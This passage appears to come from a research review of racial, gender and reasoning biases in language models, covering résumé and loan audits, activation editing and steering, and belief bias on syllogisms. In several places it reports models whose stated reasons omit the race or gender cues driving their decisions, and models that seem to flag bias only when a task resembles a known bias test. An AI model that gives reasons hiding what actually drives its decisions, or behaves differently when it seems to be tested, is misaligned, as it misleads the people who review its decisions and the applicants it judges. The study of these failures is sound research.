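| "dark", "light" and pleasantness | 1.00 → 0.97 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

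The largest racial effect was a 91% reduction for guilt between two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 without reasoning and o3 with it. Some of that difference may come from other changes in training. The Claude comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model.

We can learn very little from the Llama result. Llama 3.3 has no reasoning setting, so Apsel and Jones added "let's think step by step" to the prompt. But in the same prompt, they told the model not to include any additional text in its response. Llama probably wrote no reasoning, which would explain why its scores are almost identical in the two conditions. Gemini did have a reasoning setting, so it is the real exception.

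The test in the last row of the table is meant to measure bias about skin tone, but its labels are simply "dark" and "light". Reasoning made almost no difference to any model's result on it. Apsel and Jones suggest that this is because the words have common meanings unrelated to people. "Black" next to "convict" is much easier to recognise as a racial stereotype, and the two affected model families changed most on that test. Both results fit the idea of Sun and colleagues that models correct only what they recognise as racial, but they fit equally well with the simpler idea that there is nothing racial to correct when a model associates darkness with unpleasantness.

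Apsel and Jones also tested whether reasoning weakens associations in general. They used words such as "restore" and "cause", which are neutral in meaning but tend to appear with positive or negative words. People and models associate "cause" with bad things because it so often appears before words like "damage". Reasoning did not reduce these associations in any model, so it seems to reduce social bias by bringing in what a model has learned about stereotypes, though this contrast is based on only one set of eight words.

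Jia and colleagues found no significant benefit from reasoning when they tested ten models on 24 sets of words about patients, doctors and treatments. Racial bias averaged 0.61 on the scale from −1 to 1. Stronger associations predicted more stereotyped choices in related decisions, such as whether a Black or a white patient was more likely to resist treatment.

This conflicts with Apsel and Jones less than it seems to. Jia and colleagues based their conclusion about reasoning on a single comparison between two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Apsel and Jones found large reductions in OpenAI's models and Claude but not in Gemini, so the effect evidently depends on the developer, and DeepSeek's models may be more like Gemini. The medical words may also matter, because "non-compliant" is a less obvious racial stereotype than "criminal" and a model may be less likely to detect it.

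Lee and Lai's data suggest a reason for the difference between developers. By their analysis, whether the task involved bias came up in 88% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, compared with less than 4% for DeepSeek-R1 and the two open models. Reasoning may help only when a model has learned to look for stereotypes as it reasons. If so, scores should fall mainly in the runs where the model comments on the stereotype. Researchers could check this wherever a developer makes the reasoning visible. A model that scores lower because it recognises a well-known psychology test could still be biased in ordinary use, where the only cue may be a writer's grammar.

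## Race and gender in hiring and loan decisions

A résumé audit tests employers for discrimination by sending them job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Bertrand and Mullainathan's field experiment, described earlier, made the method famous by showing that employers favoured applicants with typically white names.

Researchers can audit a language model in the same way, with paired prompts that differ only in the applicant's name. They can test every résumé under every name, whereas an employer who received the same résumé twice would get suspicious. Companies use models to evaluate résumés, and this task looks less like a psychology experiment than sorting words into "black" and "white" does.

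The audits differ on which groups the models favour. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024) describes tests of three models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. The models significantly favoured white names in 85% of the tests and women's names in only 11%. A year later, an audit of chatbots found the opposite.

### Gaps that appeared in realistic prompts

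In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with tests in which models had looked fair. They added names and pronouns signalling a Black or white man or woman to 111 real résumés from information technology workers, then asked the model whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fairness. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between two groups with the same résumés, averaged over the four instructions.

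In the simple version, four open models showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some prompts they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. The gaps then reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

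Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta and asked for a plain yes or no. Asking for brief reasons before the answer removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also included a demand for high standards. Gender gaps followed a similar pattern and were generally smaller.

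Part of the difference between simple and realistic prompts may come from different acceptance rates. In the simple test, the four open models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants, so there was little room for any group to do better than another. With the added details, they accepted 40% to 83%. A name is most likely to matter when a candidate is borderline, and the simple test had few borderline candidates. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), another résumé audit, criticizes studies of this kind for rarely confirming that their test could detect bias at all.

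Karvonen and Marks suspected that text from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, since it praises "different voices" and "people from all backgrounds". When they deleted all such passages, the gaps stayed about the same size. The models also favoured Black and female candidates when the prompt described Palantir hiring in Texas. However, the prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, and the résumés came from a single industry.

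### Reasons that never mention race or gender

Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the model's reasons in conditions where its decisions were clearly biased, so a manager could not have caught the bias by reading them. They searched the reasons for relevant words and also had GPT-4o read them. The omission is less surprising given that the prompts asked for only one or two sentences.

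The researchers also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the name changed its decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never cited race or gender as a factor. In one case, it accepted Tamika Williams, describing her government IT experience as transferable, and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government.

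One such pair is weak evidence of bias, because a model's decision on a borderline résumé can vary by chance. But chance would favor each group about equally often, so the overall gap means that the names changed some of the decisions. Lee and Lai found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning usually mentioned bias when the task was a well-known psychology test. Claude 4 Sonnet is a different model, but the contrast suggests that a model may mention bias when the task looks like a bias test and not when it is screening résumés.

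Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance which factors to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated that step. They define an unverbalized bias as a factor that systematically changes a model's decisions but that the model rarely cites as a reason. Their program looks for such factors as follows:

1. Sort the applications into ten groups of similar ones and show three from each group to a language model, which suggests factors that might affect the decision.
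2. For each factor, have a language model write two versions of an application, one with the factor and one without it. Discard factors whose edits also change something else.
3. Give both versions to the model under test and record its decisions and reasons.
4. Drop any factor that the model cites in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.
5. Test whether the changes go one way more often than chance would allow, and repeat with more applications until the answer is clear.

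Step 5 uses only the pairs with different decisions. If n₁ is the number accepted only with the factor, n₂ the number accepted only without it, and N the total number of pairs, then

effect size = (n₁ − n₂) / N

test statistic = (n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂)

Suppose a model judges 2,000 applications and accepts 70 only when the applicant is a woman and 30 only when the applicant is a man. The effect size is 40/2,000, or 2 percentage points. The test statistic is 40²/100 = 16. A value at least that large would occur less than once in 10,000 tests if gender made no difference. Because the program tests many factors, it divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of factors. This makes false alarms rare, but the program misses some weak biases.

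Arcuschin and colleagues ran the program on seven models and three tasks: hiring, loan approval and university admissions. Every unmentioned gender bias it found favoured women, and every unmentioned bias about race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Most effects were between 2 and 6 points.

The program also found factors that few people would have thought to test. QwQ-32B preferred applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. Two Gemma models were more willing to lend to people who wrote formally or had good English. A model could therefore favor a minority applicant because of their name but penalize them for how they write, which would fit the prejudice against dialect that Hofmann and colleagues found.

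Grok 4.1 Fast had few unmentioned biases because it often mentioned demographics openly. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In university admissions it counted an applicant's background as a point in favour, while in loan decisions it called such information irrelevant. Because the test counts only unmentioned biases, a model can pass it by stating a preference openly, without being any fairer.

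The researchers checked the program by telling a Gemma model to apply certain biases, either secretly or openly. The program detected 85% of the secret biases and correctly filtered out all the open ones. But it can find only factors that the first language model suggests, and an unmentioned factor isn't always improper. The hiring task also covered only one job, software engineer, which limits what it can show about gender.

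### Editing race and gender out of the activations

Since instructions against bias had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to change what the models compute. They used affine concept editing, which moves the activations to a neutral point along a direction for race and another for gender. They found the directions using short, artificial decision scenarios, not the résumés, so the résumés tested whether the edit would carry over to new material. For each layer, the method works like this:

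1. Average the activations over all words in the scenarios about each group, which gives r₊ for one group (say, women) and r₋ for the other.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number in the result by σ, that number's standard deviation, plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero. Rescale the result to length 1:

   u = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + ε), rescaled to length 1

3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along this direction:

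   b = ½ (r₊·u + r₋·u)

4. Whenever the model processes a new word, move its activation h to the midpoint for race and for gender:

   h′ = h − (h·u_race − b_race) u_race − (h·u_gender − b_gender) u_gender

The two-dimensional example from the first section shows what step 4 does. There the direction from men to women was v = (2, 1), and the nurse sentence had the activation (3, 4), whose dot product with v was 10. The midpoint between women and men was 8.5. If both numbers vary equally, so that dividing by σ doesn't turn the direction, the edit gives

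h′ = (3, 4) − ((10 − 8.5)/5)(2, 1) = (2.4, 3.7)

The dot product of (2.4, 3.7) with v is 8.5, so the sentence now lies halfway between the groups. Karvonen and Marks found that plain ablation, which sets this product to zero, worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

In real activations, some numbers vary much more than others, so dividing by σ turns u away from the line between the two averages. The averages may still differ after the edit, so the edit lacks LEACE's guarantee against linear classifiers. But it did change the decisions, which is what matters here. The remaining bias was typically under 1 point and always under 2.5, including in prompts with strict selection.

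The edit had some side effects. The table gives each model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the share of applicants it accepted in the realistic setting, before and after editing:

| Model | MMLU | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

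Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. If the edit had only raised everyone to the level of the favoured group, closing a gap of 12 points would have raised the average by about 6. The average rose by 13.5, so the edit clearly affected more than race and gender, and it probably made the model more lenient in general.

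One test removed names from the résumés. Each candidate instead belonged to an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Deleting names, a common way to make hiring fairer, would therefore not have prevented this bias.

A college also suggests prestige and region, so the preference alone doesn't show that the models were responding to race. But the edit greatly reduced the gap, even though its directions came from scenarios that never involved these colleges. The best explanation is that the models inferred race from the college and represented it in much the same way as when they inferred it from a name.

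### Small models that preferred white and Asian applicants

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found a different pattern in two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They gave the models short profiles of university and job applicants, each with a name that suggested the applicant's race. Gemma favoured white and Asian applicants for both university admission and jobs. Llama selected 60% more Asian than white applicants for jobs.

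The researchers wanted to study the mechanism, so they chose prompts that produced racial differences. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how common such bias is. Telling the models to be fair either did not help or made things worse. Adding "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion" more than doubled Gemma's bias score in hiring, and several stronger instructions made it reject every applicant.

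Nguyen and Tan then looked for a race subspace, a set of directions that together carry what the model uses about an applicant's race. If h_A and h_B are the activations for two applicants, they replaced h_A with

h′ = (the part of h_A outside the subspace) + (the part of h_B inside it)

An algorithm searched for the subspace that made the model decide about one applicant as if they had another applicant's name. In Gemma, the best subspace produced the intended admissions decision 85% of the time. It had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions, so it may well have encoded more than race.

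Replacing each applicant's part of the subspace with the average over all races reduced Gemma's bias score by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. The first two rows of this table show the effect on admissions. The last row comes from a separate test without any editing, in which the prompt stated the applicant's race and gave no name:

| Share admitted by Gemma | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
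|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race signalled by name | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| Race signalled by name, subspace averaged | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| Race stated | 68.0% | 57.0% | 70.8% | 18.8% |

After averaging, the gaps were smaller but the order had partly reversed, with Black applicants doing best and white applicants worst. In the last row, the same model that favoured white names admitted fewer than one in five applicants described in the prompt as white.

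Editing the subspace found in admissions also reduced bias in hiring, but not reliably when the prompt changed. Presenting the same information as a bulleted list made the edited model reject nearly everyone. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the subspace reduced bias about as much as averaging the whole activation, so targeting the subspace seemed to have no added benefit.

Karvonen and Marks's directions carried over much better than Nguyen and Tan's subspace, perhaps because the models were larger or the method was different. Karvonen and Marks used one direction each for race and gender, computed from averages over many words, and edited every layer. Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last word, using a large subspace that an algorithm had fitted to one kind of decision. Fitting so many dimensions can easily pick up features of the prompt along with race. Nobody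 has yet run both methods on the same model, which would show whether the method explains the difference.

### Equal approval rates, different activations

A model can also represent race without letting it affect the decision. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Gemma-3 12B's mortgage decisions on 1,500 pairs of applications that were identical except for the applicant's name, which was typically Black in one and typically white in the other. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with white names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, and the approvals in those pairs were split almost evenly between the two groups.

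The researchers then compared the activations within each pair at the last word of the prompt, where the model makes its decision:

μ = average of (h_Black − h_white) over all pairs

The length of μ grew from nearly zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the next-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as the model amplifying information about race and suppressing it just before the answer. But activations in general can become larger in later layers. μ was about 1% of the size of the activations both in the layer where its growth began and in the layer where it peaked, so it hardly grew relative to them between those layers.

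The researchers tested whether this information could affect decisions by adding multiples of μ to steer the model towards Black names and subtracting them to steer it towards white names. In the middle layers, adding 40 times μ turned nearly all of 32 approved applications with white names into denials. Steering towards white names rarely turned denials for Black names into approvals, and it didn't turn approvals for Black names into denials.

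Tripathy and Buckmann call this a directional bias. But we would expect much of the pattern if μ pointed from "approve" towards "deny", since adding it would then cause denials and subtracting it would not. We would also expect subtracting it to cause approvals. It rarely did, perhaps because many of the denied applicants had such poor credit that a change of this size was not enough to reverse the decision. A link between "Black" and "deny" would still be troubling, but that link alone could explain most of the asymmetry.

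The push was also very large. If μ is 1% of an activation, 40 times μ is 40% of it, far more than the change from swapping a name. As a control, the researchers computed μ from names within the same racial group, and this vector had much less effect. But it was also much shorter, so multiplying it by 40 gave a weaker push. A fair control would have used a vector of the same length. Their finding that μ from later layers worked even better in a middle layer has the same problem, because the later vectors were longer.

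In Qwen2.5 14B, steering worked best on applications with Black names, the reverse of Gemma-3. If both models had absorbed the same prejudice from similar text, we would expect steering to work best on the same group's applications in both. A sparse autoencoder didn't help explain the difference, since none of the Gemma features that responded most to race had an obviously racial meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering mostly made the output incoherent.

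### Whether an unused difference is a bias

Gemma-3 treated the mortgage applicants almost identically, so the difference in its activations is not a social bias in the sense used so far. Removing information about what a name suggests would not make these decisions fairer, and a model needs that information for other tasks, just as it needs information about gender to choose pronouns.

Tripathy and Buckmann reply that hidden differences are dangerous because something may bring them out. They had another language model search for prompts that would lower approvals for Black names without asking for discrimination. With the most effective prompt, the model approved 37.6% of applicants with white names and 10.0% of those with Black names. But that prompt told the model to consider an applicant's "name and regional markers", which comes close to asking for discrimination. The search produced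 four prompts. The two that mentioned names had the largest effects, and the other two produced gaps of about 8 and 2 percentage points.

They also trained the model to reject applicants with Black names by adjusting fewer than 6,000 of its 12 billion parameters, and it soon did so. The training cost less than a dollar, which makes this a real security problem. But the result is weak evidence of prejudice, because the same training could presumably teach a model to reject everyone whose name begins with J.

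Ordinary changes to a prompt are a better reason to worry, because they can turn a fair result into an unfair one, as Karvonen and Marks found when they added a company description. In their tests, Gemma-3 12B favoured Black candidates. Someone predicting its hiring decisions from the mortgage steering results would probably have been wrong. Internal tests can therefore show that a model has the information it would need to discriminate, but only tests of its decisions can show whether it does so and against whom.

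### Averages that hide bias in particular jobs

Most audits use invented applications, so they can't show what happens to real people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers. Algorithms from one company had assessed all the applications. General (2026) identifies the hiring platform as pymetrics in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*.

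The researchers used the four-fifths rule from US employment practice, which flags a job when the algorithm recommends any group at less than 80% of the rate for the most-recommended group. For example, if it recommends 50% of white applicants, it must recommend at least 40% of Black applicants to avoid a flag. About 26% of applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people were for jobs where the algorithm failed this test for their group. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, equal recommendation rates would have sent 40,000 more of their applications to the next stage.

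Pooling all the jobs hid the disparities. For example, an algorithm might recommend 60% of Black and 40% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 20% of Black and 40% of white applicants for finance jobs. If half of each group applied for each kind of job, both groups would have an overall rate of 40%, even though Black applicants for finance jobs were half as likely to be recommended as white applicants. Earlier research had pooled the company's data in this way and found little disparity.

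These results concern real decisions, but unlike in a résumé audit, the applicants differed in more than race, so the data can't show how much of the gap race itself caused. Stanford HAI stated that the system "discriminated," but the four-fifths rule can't establish that. The algorithms scored the platform's own assessments, so these findings neither confirm nor contradict those about chatbots reading résumés.

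A large résumé audit published in *PNAS* in November 2026 found a similar problem with averages for gender. The researchers, at Bocconi University, had registered their plans as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (2024). They studied how models write résumés and how models screen them. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify it 81% of the time. So a model that screens such a résumé may be able to infer gender from the way another model wrote it.

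When models scored the applicants, the average gap between men and women was close to zero. But women did worse in some male-dominated occupations, and men did worse in some female-dominated ones. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, reports that scores differed by about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. It also reports that where women made up less than 10% of workers, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower. The average gap in recommended pay it reports is 1.6%, far smaller than the real pay gap.

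Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, told SMC España that this pattern explains why earlier studies conflicted, since opposite effects in different jobs cancel out. It probably explains only some of the conflict. Information technology and software engineering employ mostly men, so if the pattern held, models would favour men there. But Karvonen and Marks, and Arcuschin and colleagues, used these fields and found that models favoured women.

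### Why the bias runs in opposite directions

In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave mid-sized open models 332,044 real job advertisements and found that most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) tested 320 first names across 40 occupations. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an audit of five leading models with about 361,000 invented résumés.

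| Audit | Models | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|
| University of Washington | three models that rank documents | white and male names |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | mid-sized open models | mostly men |
| Nghiem and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B | white women |
| VoxDev | five leading models | women, while Black men did worst |
| Nguyen and Tan | Gemma 2B, Llama 3.2 3B | white and Asian applicants (Gemma), Asian and Latino applicants (Llama) |
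| Karvonen and Marks | larger open models and commercial chatbots | Black people and women |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | seven larger models | minorities and women |

Model size alone probably doesn't explain which applicants the models favoured. The two smallest models favoured white or Asian applicants and many larger ones favoured Black applicants, but Llama 3 70B preferred white women and is larger than any of the open models that Karvonen and Marks tested. The small models may also have had less thorough post-training, so any apparent effect of size could be an effect of training. Auditing several sizes of one model with the same prompts would be a better test of the effect of size.

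Prompts affect how much bias appears. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had models choose between CVs. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* reports that models making such choices picked women more often than equally qualified men, but came closer to parity when they judged each CV separately. A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a decision. In the *PNAS* study, asking for neutrality made almost no difference, while asking models to favour women shifted scores by more than 20%.

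A prompt might also change the direction of bias if a model imitates the hiring practices it associates with a particular company. Deleting Meta's diversity policies from the prompt doesn't rule this out, because the model could have learned about them in training. But a model seems less likely to associate the same practices with both General Motors and Palantir in Texas, and the gaps had the same direction for those companies too. The prompt seems to have more influence on whether a bias appears than on which groups it favors.

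The training text is the most natural explanation for bias that follows the historical pattern. The models in the *PNAS* study favoured men in men's jobs and women in women's jobs, matching the associations in the word vectors of Caliskan and colleagues. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found a similar link with occupational segregation. The University of Washington's results also fit this explanation, because developers train those models to compare documents, not to be tactful assistants. But bias can also develop without stereotypes in the text. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, reports that models formed preferences about invented groups during a hiring game.

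The leading explanation for the bias in favour of Black and female candidates is that post-training overcorrected. Developers try to stop their models discriminating against these groups, and the models might learn to favour them when a case is close. This would explain why models from competing companies err in the same direction. It also fits Nguyen and Tan's finding that Gemma favoured white applicants when it had only their names but disfavoured them when the prompt stated their race. Haq and Saldías had similarly argued that safety training makes models react more to words that name a group than to subtler signs.

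Gemma could have learned even that reversal from text alone, since Americans have written a great deal about race in university admissions, much of it claiming that being white counts against an applicant. The case for post-training as the cause therefore rests on a pattern across finished models, not on a comparison of the same model before and after post-training. Such a comparison is hard because base models are poor at following instructions. When Tripathy and Buckmann tried the base version of Gemma-3 on their mortgage applications, it approved every one. Developers could get around this by first teaching a base model only to answer yes or no on résumés without names, then auditing it at each later stage of training.

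## Judging arguments by whether the conclusion is believable

Whether to interview a borderline candidate has no single correct answer, so the résumé audits could only check whether models treated groups alike. Logic is easier to mark. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and it makes no difference whether the premises are true in fact. These four arguments are syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises:

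| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All dogs are mammals. All mammals are animals. So all dogs are animals. | All dogs are cats. All cats are reptiles. So all dogs are reptiles. |
| Invalid | All dogs are animals. All mammals are animals. So all dogs are mammals. | All dogs are animals. All cats are animals. So all dogs are cats. |

The two arguments in each row have the same form, so anyone judging by logic alone would give them the same verdict. People often accept the invalid argument concluding that dogs are mammals and reject the valid one concluding that dogs are reptiles. Psychologists call this belief bias, or a content effect, and language models show it too.

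### Belief against logic in people

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students short passages and asked whether a conclusion followed. In one problem, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although that is true. The table shows how many students accepted each kind of conclusion in three experiments:

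| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Second (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Third (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

Belief affected judgments of invalid arguments more than valid ones. In the first experiment, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 84 percentage points for invalid arguments and 46 for valid ones. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, describe two main explanations. People may check the logic only when they find the conclusion unbelievable, or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. In the third experiment, the instructions stressed that students should answer yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage, but the bias remained.

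The same student could follow logic on one problem and belief on another. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 students who accepted one argument, nine also accepted the other. Of the 16 who rejected it, eight accepted the other. Evans and colleagues concluded that logic and belief compete within each person.

Psychologists developed this idea into dual-process theory, in which a fast, intuitive process relies on belief and a slower, deliberate one can work through the logic. Robison and Unsworth (2016) found in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* that people take longer and make more mistakes when belief and logic conflict, which fits the theory. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* argues for a version in which the two processes run in parallel and people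 need time to resolve the conflict between them.

### Three tasks for people and models

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave the same problems to people and to five language models, now several generations old. They wrote the problems for the study so that the models could not have seen the answers in training.

The easiest task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". People and models usually chose the logical answer, that seas are smaller than puddles, and believability made no significant difference to their accuracy.

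Believability strongly affected how people and all five models judged syllogisms. People's judgments depended more on logic when the conclusion was unbelievable, as in the 1983 experiments. The same was true of three of the models, but not of Chinchilla or the smaller version of PaLM 2.

The hardest task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you have to turn over D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. Earlier studies had found that people do much better with a familiar rule, such as that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. In this experiment, even with realistic rules, only the 15% of people who took longest to answer did better than chance. The models generally did better than people, and they too were more accurate with realistic rules, although for two of them the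 difference was only marginally significant. When they made mistakes, people tended to pick the two cards mentioned in the rule, while models more often picked a card to which the rule didn't apply, such as F.

Models also tended to get the same problems wrong as people did, even among syllogisms of the same type, and they were more confident on problems that people answered quickly. Instruction-tuned models did not differ consistently from base models, so the content effect doesn't seem to depend on post-training.

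### Measuring the effect in ten newer models

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 syllogisms from ten sets of terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. The syllogisms cover all 64 possible combinations of premises, and half have true conclusions. Ten open models from the Qwen and Gemma families had to call each one valid or invalid. If A is a model's accuracy on a group of arguments, then

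content effect = ½ [A(valid, believable) − A(valid, unbelievable) + A(invalid, unbelievable) − A(invalid, believable)]

Each subtraction compares arguments where belief suggests the right answer with arguments where it suggests the wrong one. A score of 0 means that believability makes no difference, and 1 means that it decides every answer. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-32B:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
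|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 60.92% |
| Invalid | 67.50% | 98.04% |

The content effect is ½ [(100 − 60.92) + (98.04 − 67.50)] = ½ (39.08 + 30.54) ≈ 34.8 percentage points, or 0.348. All ten models showed the effect, from 0.063 for Qwen3-32B to 0.418 for Qwen2.5-7B. The same formula gives between about 0.4 and 0.65 for the 1983 students, but they judged different syllogisms, so this doesn't show that the models are less biased than people.

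The models' typical mistake was also different from the students'. The models tended to reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, while the students tended to accept invalid arguments with believable ones. Believability affected nine of the ten models more on valid arguments than on invalid ones, and it affected the tenth equally on both. Qwen2.5-7B recognised every valid argument with a believable conclusion but only 29% of those with an unbelievable one. On invalid arguments, a believable conclusion lowered its accuracy only from 93% to 81%.

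This difference should make us doubt that the models simply copied people, but the evidence is not strong, because the 1983 experiments used only a few forms of syllogism and the newer set may include many invalid arguments that are easy to reject. Lampinen and colleagues did give people and models the same syllogisms, and found the human pattern in three of the five models they tested.

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) also found significant belief bias in most of the models it tested. Prior beliefs can mislead models on other tasks too. *DERELAB* (2026) found that models including GPT-5.1 often failed to change a conclusion when new evidence weakened it.

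### Two directions that overlap

To see how models confuse believability with logic, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed two difference-of-means directions from the activations just before the answer:

v_validity = mean(activations before "valid") − mean(activations before "invalid")

v_plausibility = mean(activations before "true") − mean(activations before "false")

For the second direction, the models judged whether single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", were true. The researchers grouped the activations by the models' answers, whether or not they were correct, because they wanted to know what the models treated as valid or true.

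Researchers tested each direction by steering against the model's answer. If the model was about to answer "valid", they subtracted the validity direction, and if "invalid", they added it. This reversed nearly every answer in late layers of Qwen2.5-32B and almost none in early layers.

The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64 in the layers where steering worked well in the two models that the researchers examined most closely. As controls, the researchers computed one direction separating harmless from harmful requests and another separating broader from narrower categories. The cosine similarities between these and the validity direction were much closer to zero, between −0.17 and 0.13. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, moving the activations one unit along the first also moves them 0.6 units along the second. Anything that makes a conclusion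 look true could therefore also push the model towards answering "valid".

In steering experiments, adding or subtracting the plausibility direction could reverse a model's judgements of validity, and doing the same with the validity direction could reverse its judgements of truth. In nine of the ten models, steering at one or more layers reversed more than 75% of answers. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was also larger when the two directions were more similar, rising by about 0.056 for each 0.1 increase in similarity (p = 0.017). These combinations come from only ten models, so the evidence for this correlation is weaker than a sample of 57 would suggest.

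A simpler explanation for some of the overlap is that "valid" and "true" both express approval, so the two directions might share a general component for "yes". The controls don't rule this out, because neither "harmless" nor "broader category" is as close to a plain "yes" as "valid" and "true" are. A better control would be a direction that separates correct sums from incorrect ones. If it were as similar to the validity direction as the truth direction is, we could learn little about belief from the overlap. The correlation with the content effect is some evidence against this explanation, since a shared "yes" component would not obviously make a model more biased.

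In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a related overlap. Using probes, they could read information about both validity and plausibility most easily in the third quarter of the models' layers.

### Steering against the bias

If the model confuses two judgements, strengthening what is specific to one of them might help. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the activations from each task and subtracted:

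d = mean(activations when judging validity) − mean(activations when judging truth)

They then added 1.5 times d at a single layer while the model judged syllogisms. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, and accuracy rose slightly from 81.6% to 82.2%.

In these results, the model made nearly as many mistakes as before, but they were spread more evenly. The reported accuracy is the average over the four groups of arguments, so we can work out the accuracy for each pair of groups. It rose from 64% to about 79% where belief suggested the wrong answer, but fell from 99% to about 86% where belief suggested the right one. For Qwen3-14B, the paper reports a drop in the content effect from 0.213 to 0.043 and a rise in accuracy from 86.5% to 96.7%, which would be a real improvement. However, the paper also gives 96.7% as that model's accuracy with chain of thought, so one of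 the two figures may be an error. It is also unclear whether d separates the two concepts or works more like a stronger instruction to judge the logic.

Valentino and colleagues computed their steering direction from the activations that led to right and wrong answers. At the best steering strength, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 58% to 74% and lowered their measure of the content effect from 44 to 6 points. It didn't help two of the eight models when the prompt contained no examples. Steering one way generally made models better at recognising valid arguments, and steering the other way made them better at recognising invalid ones, which suggests that steering mostly pushed them towards one verdict or the other.

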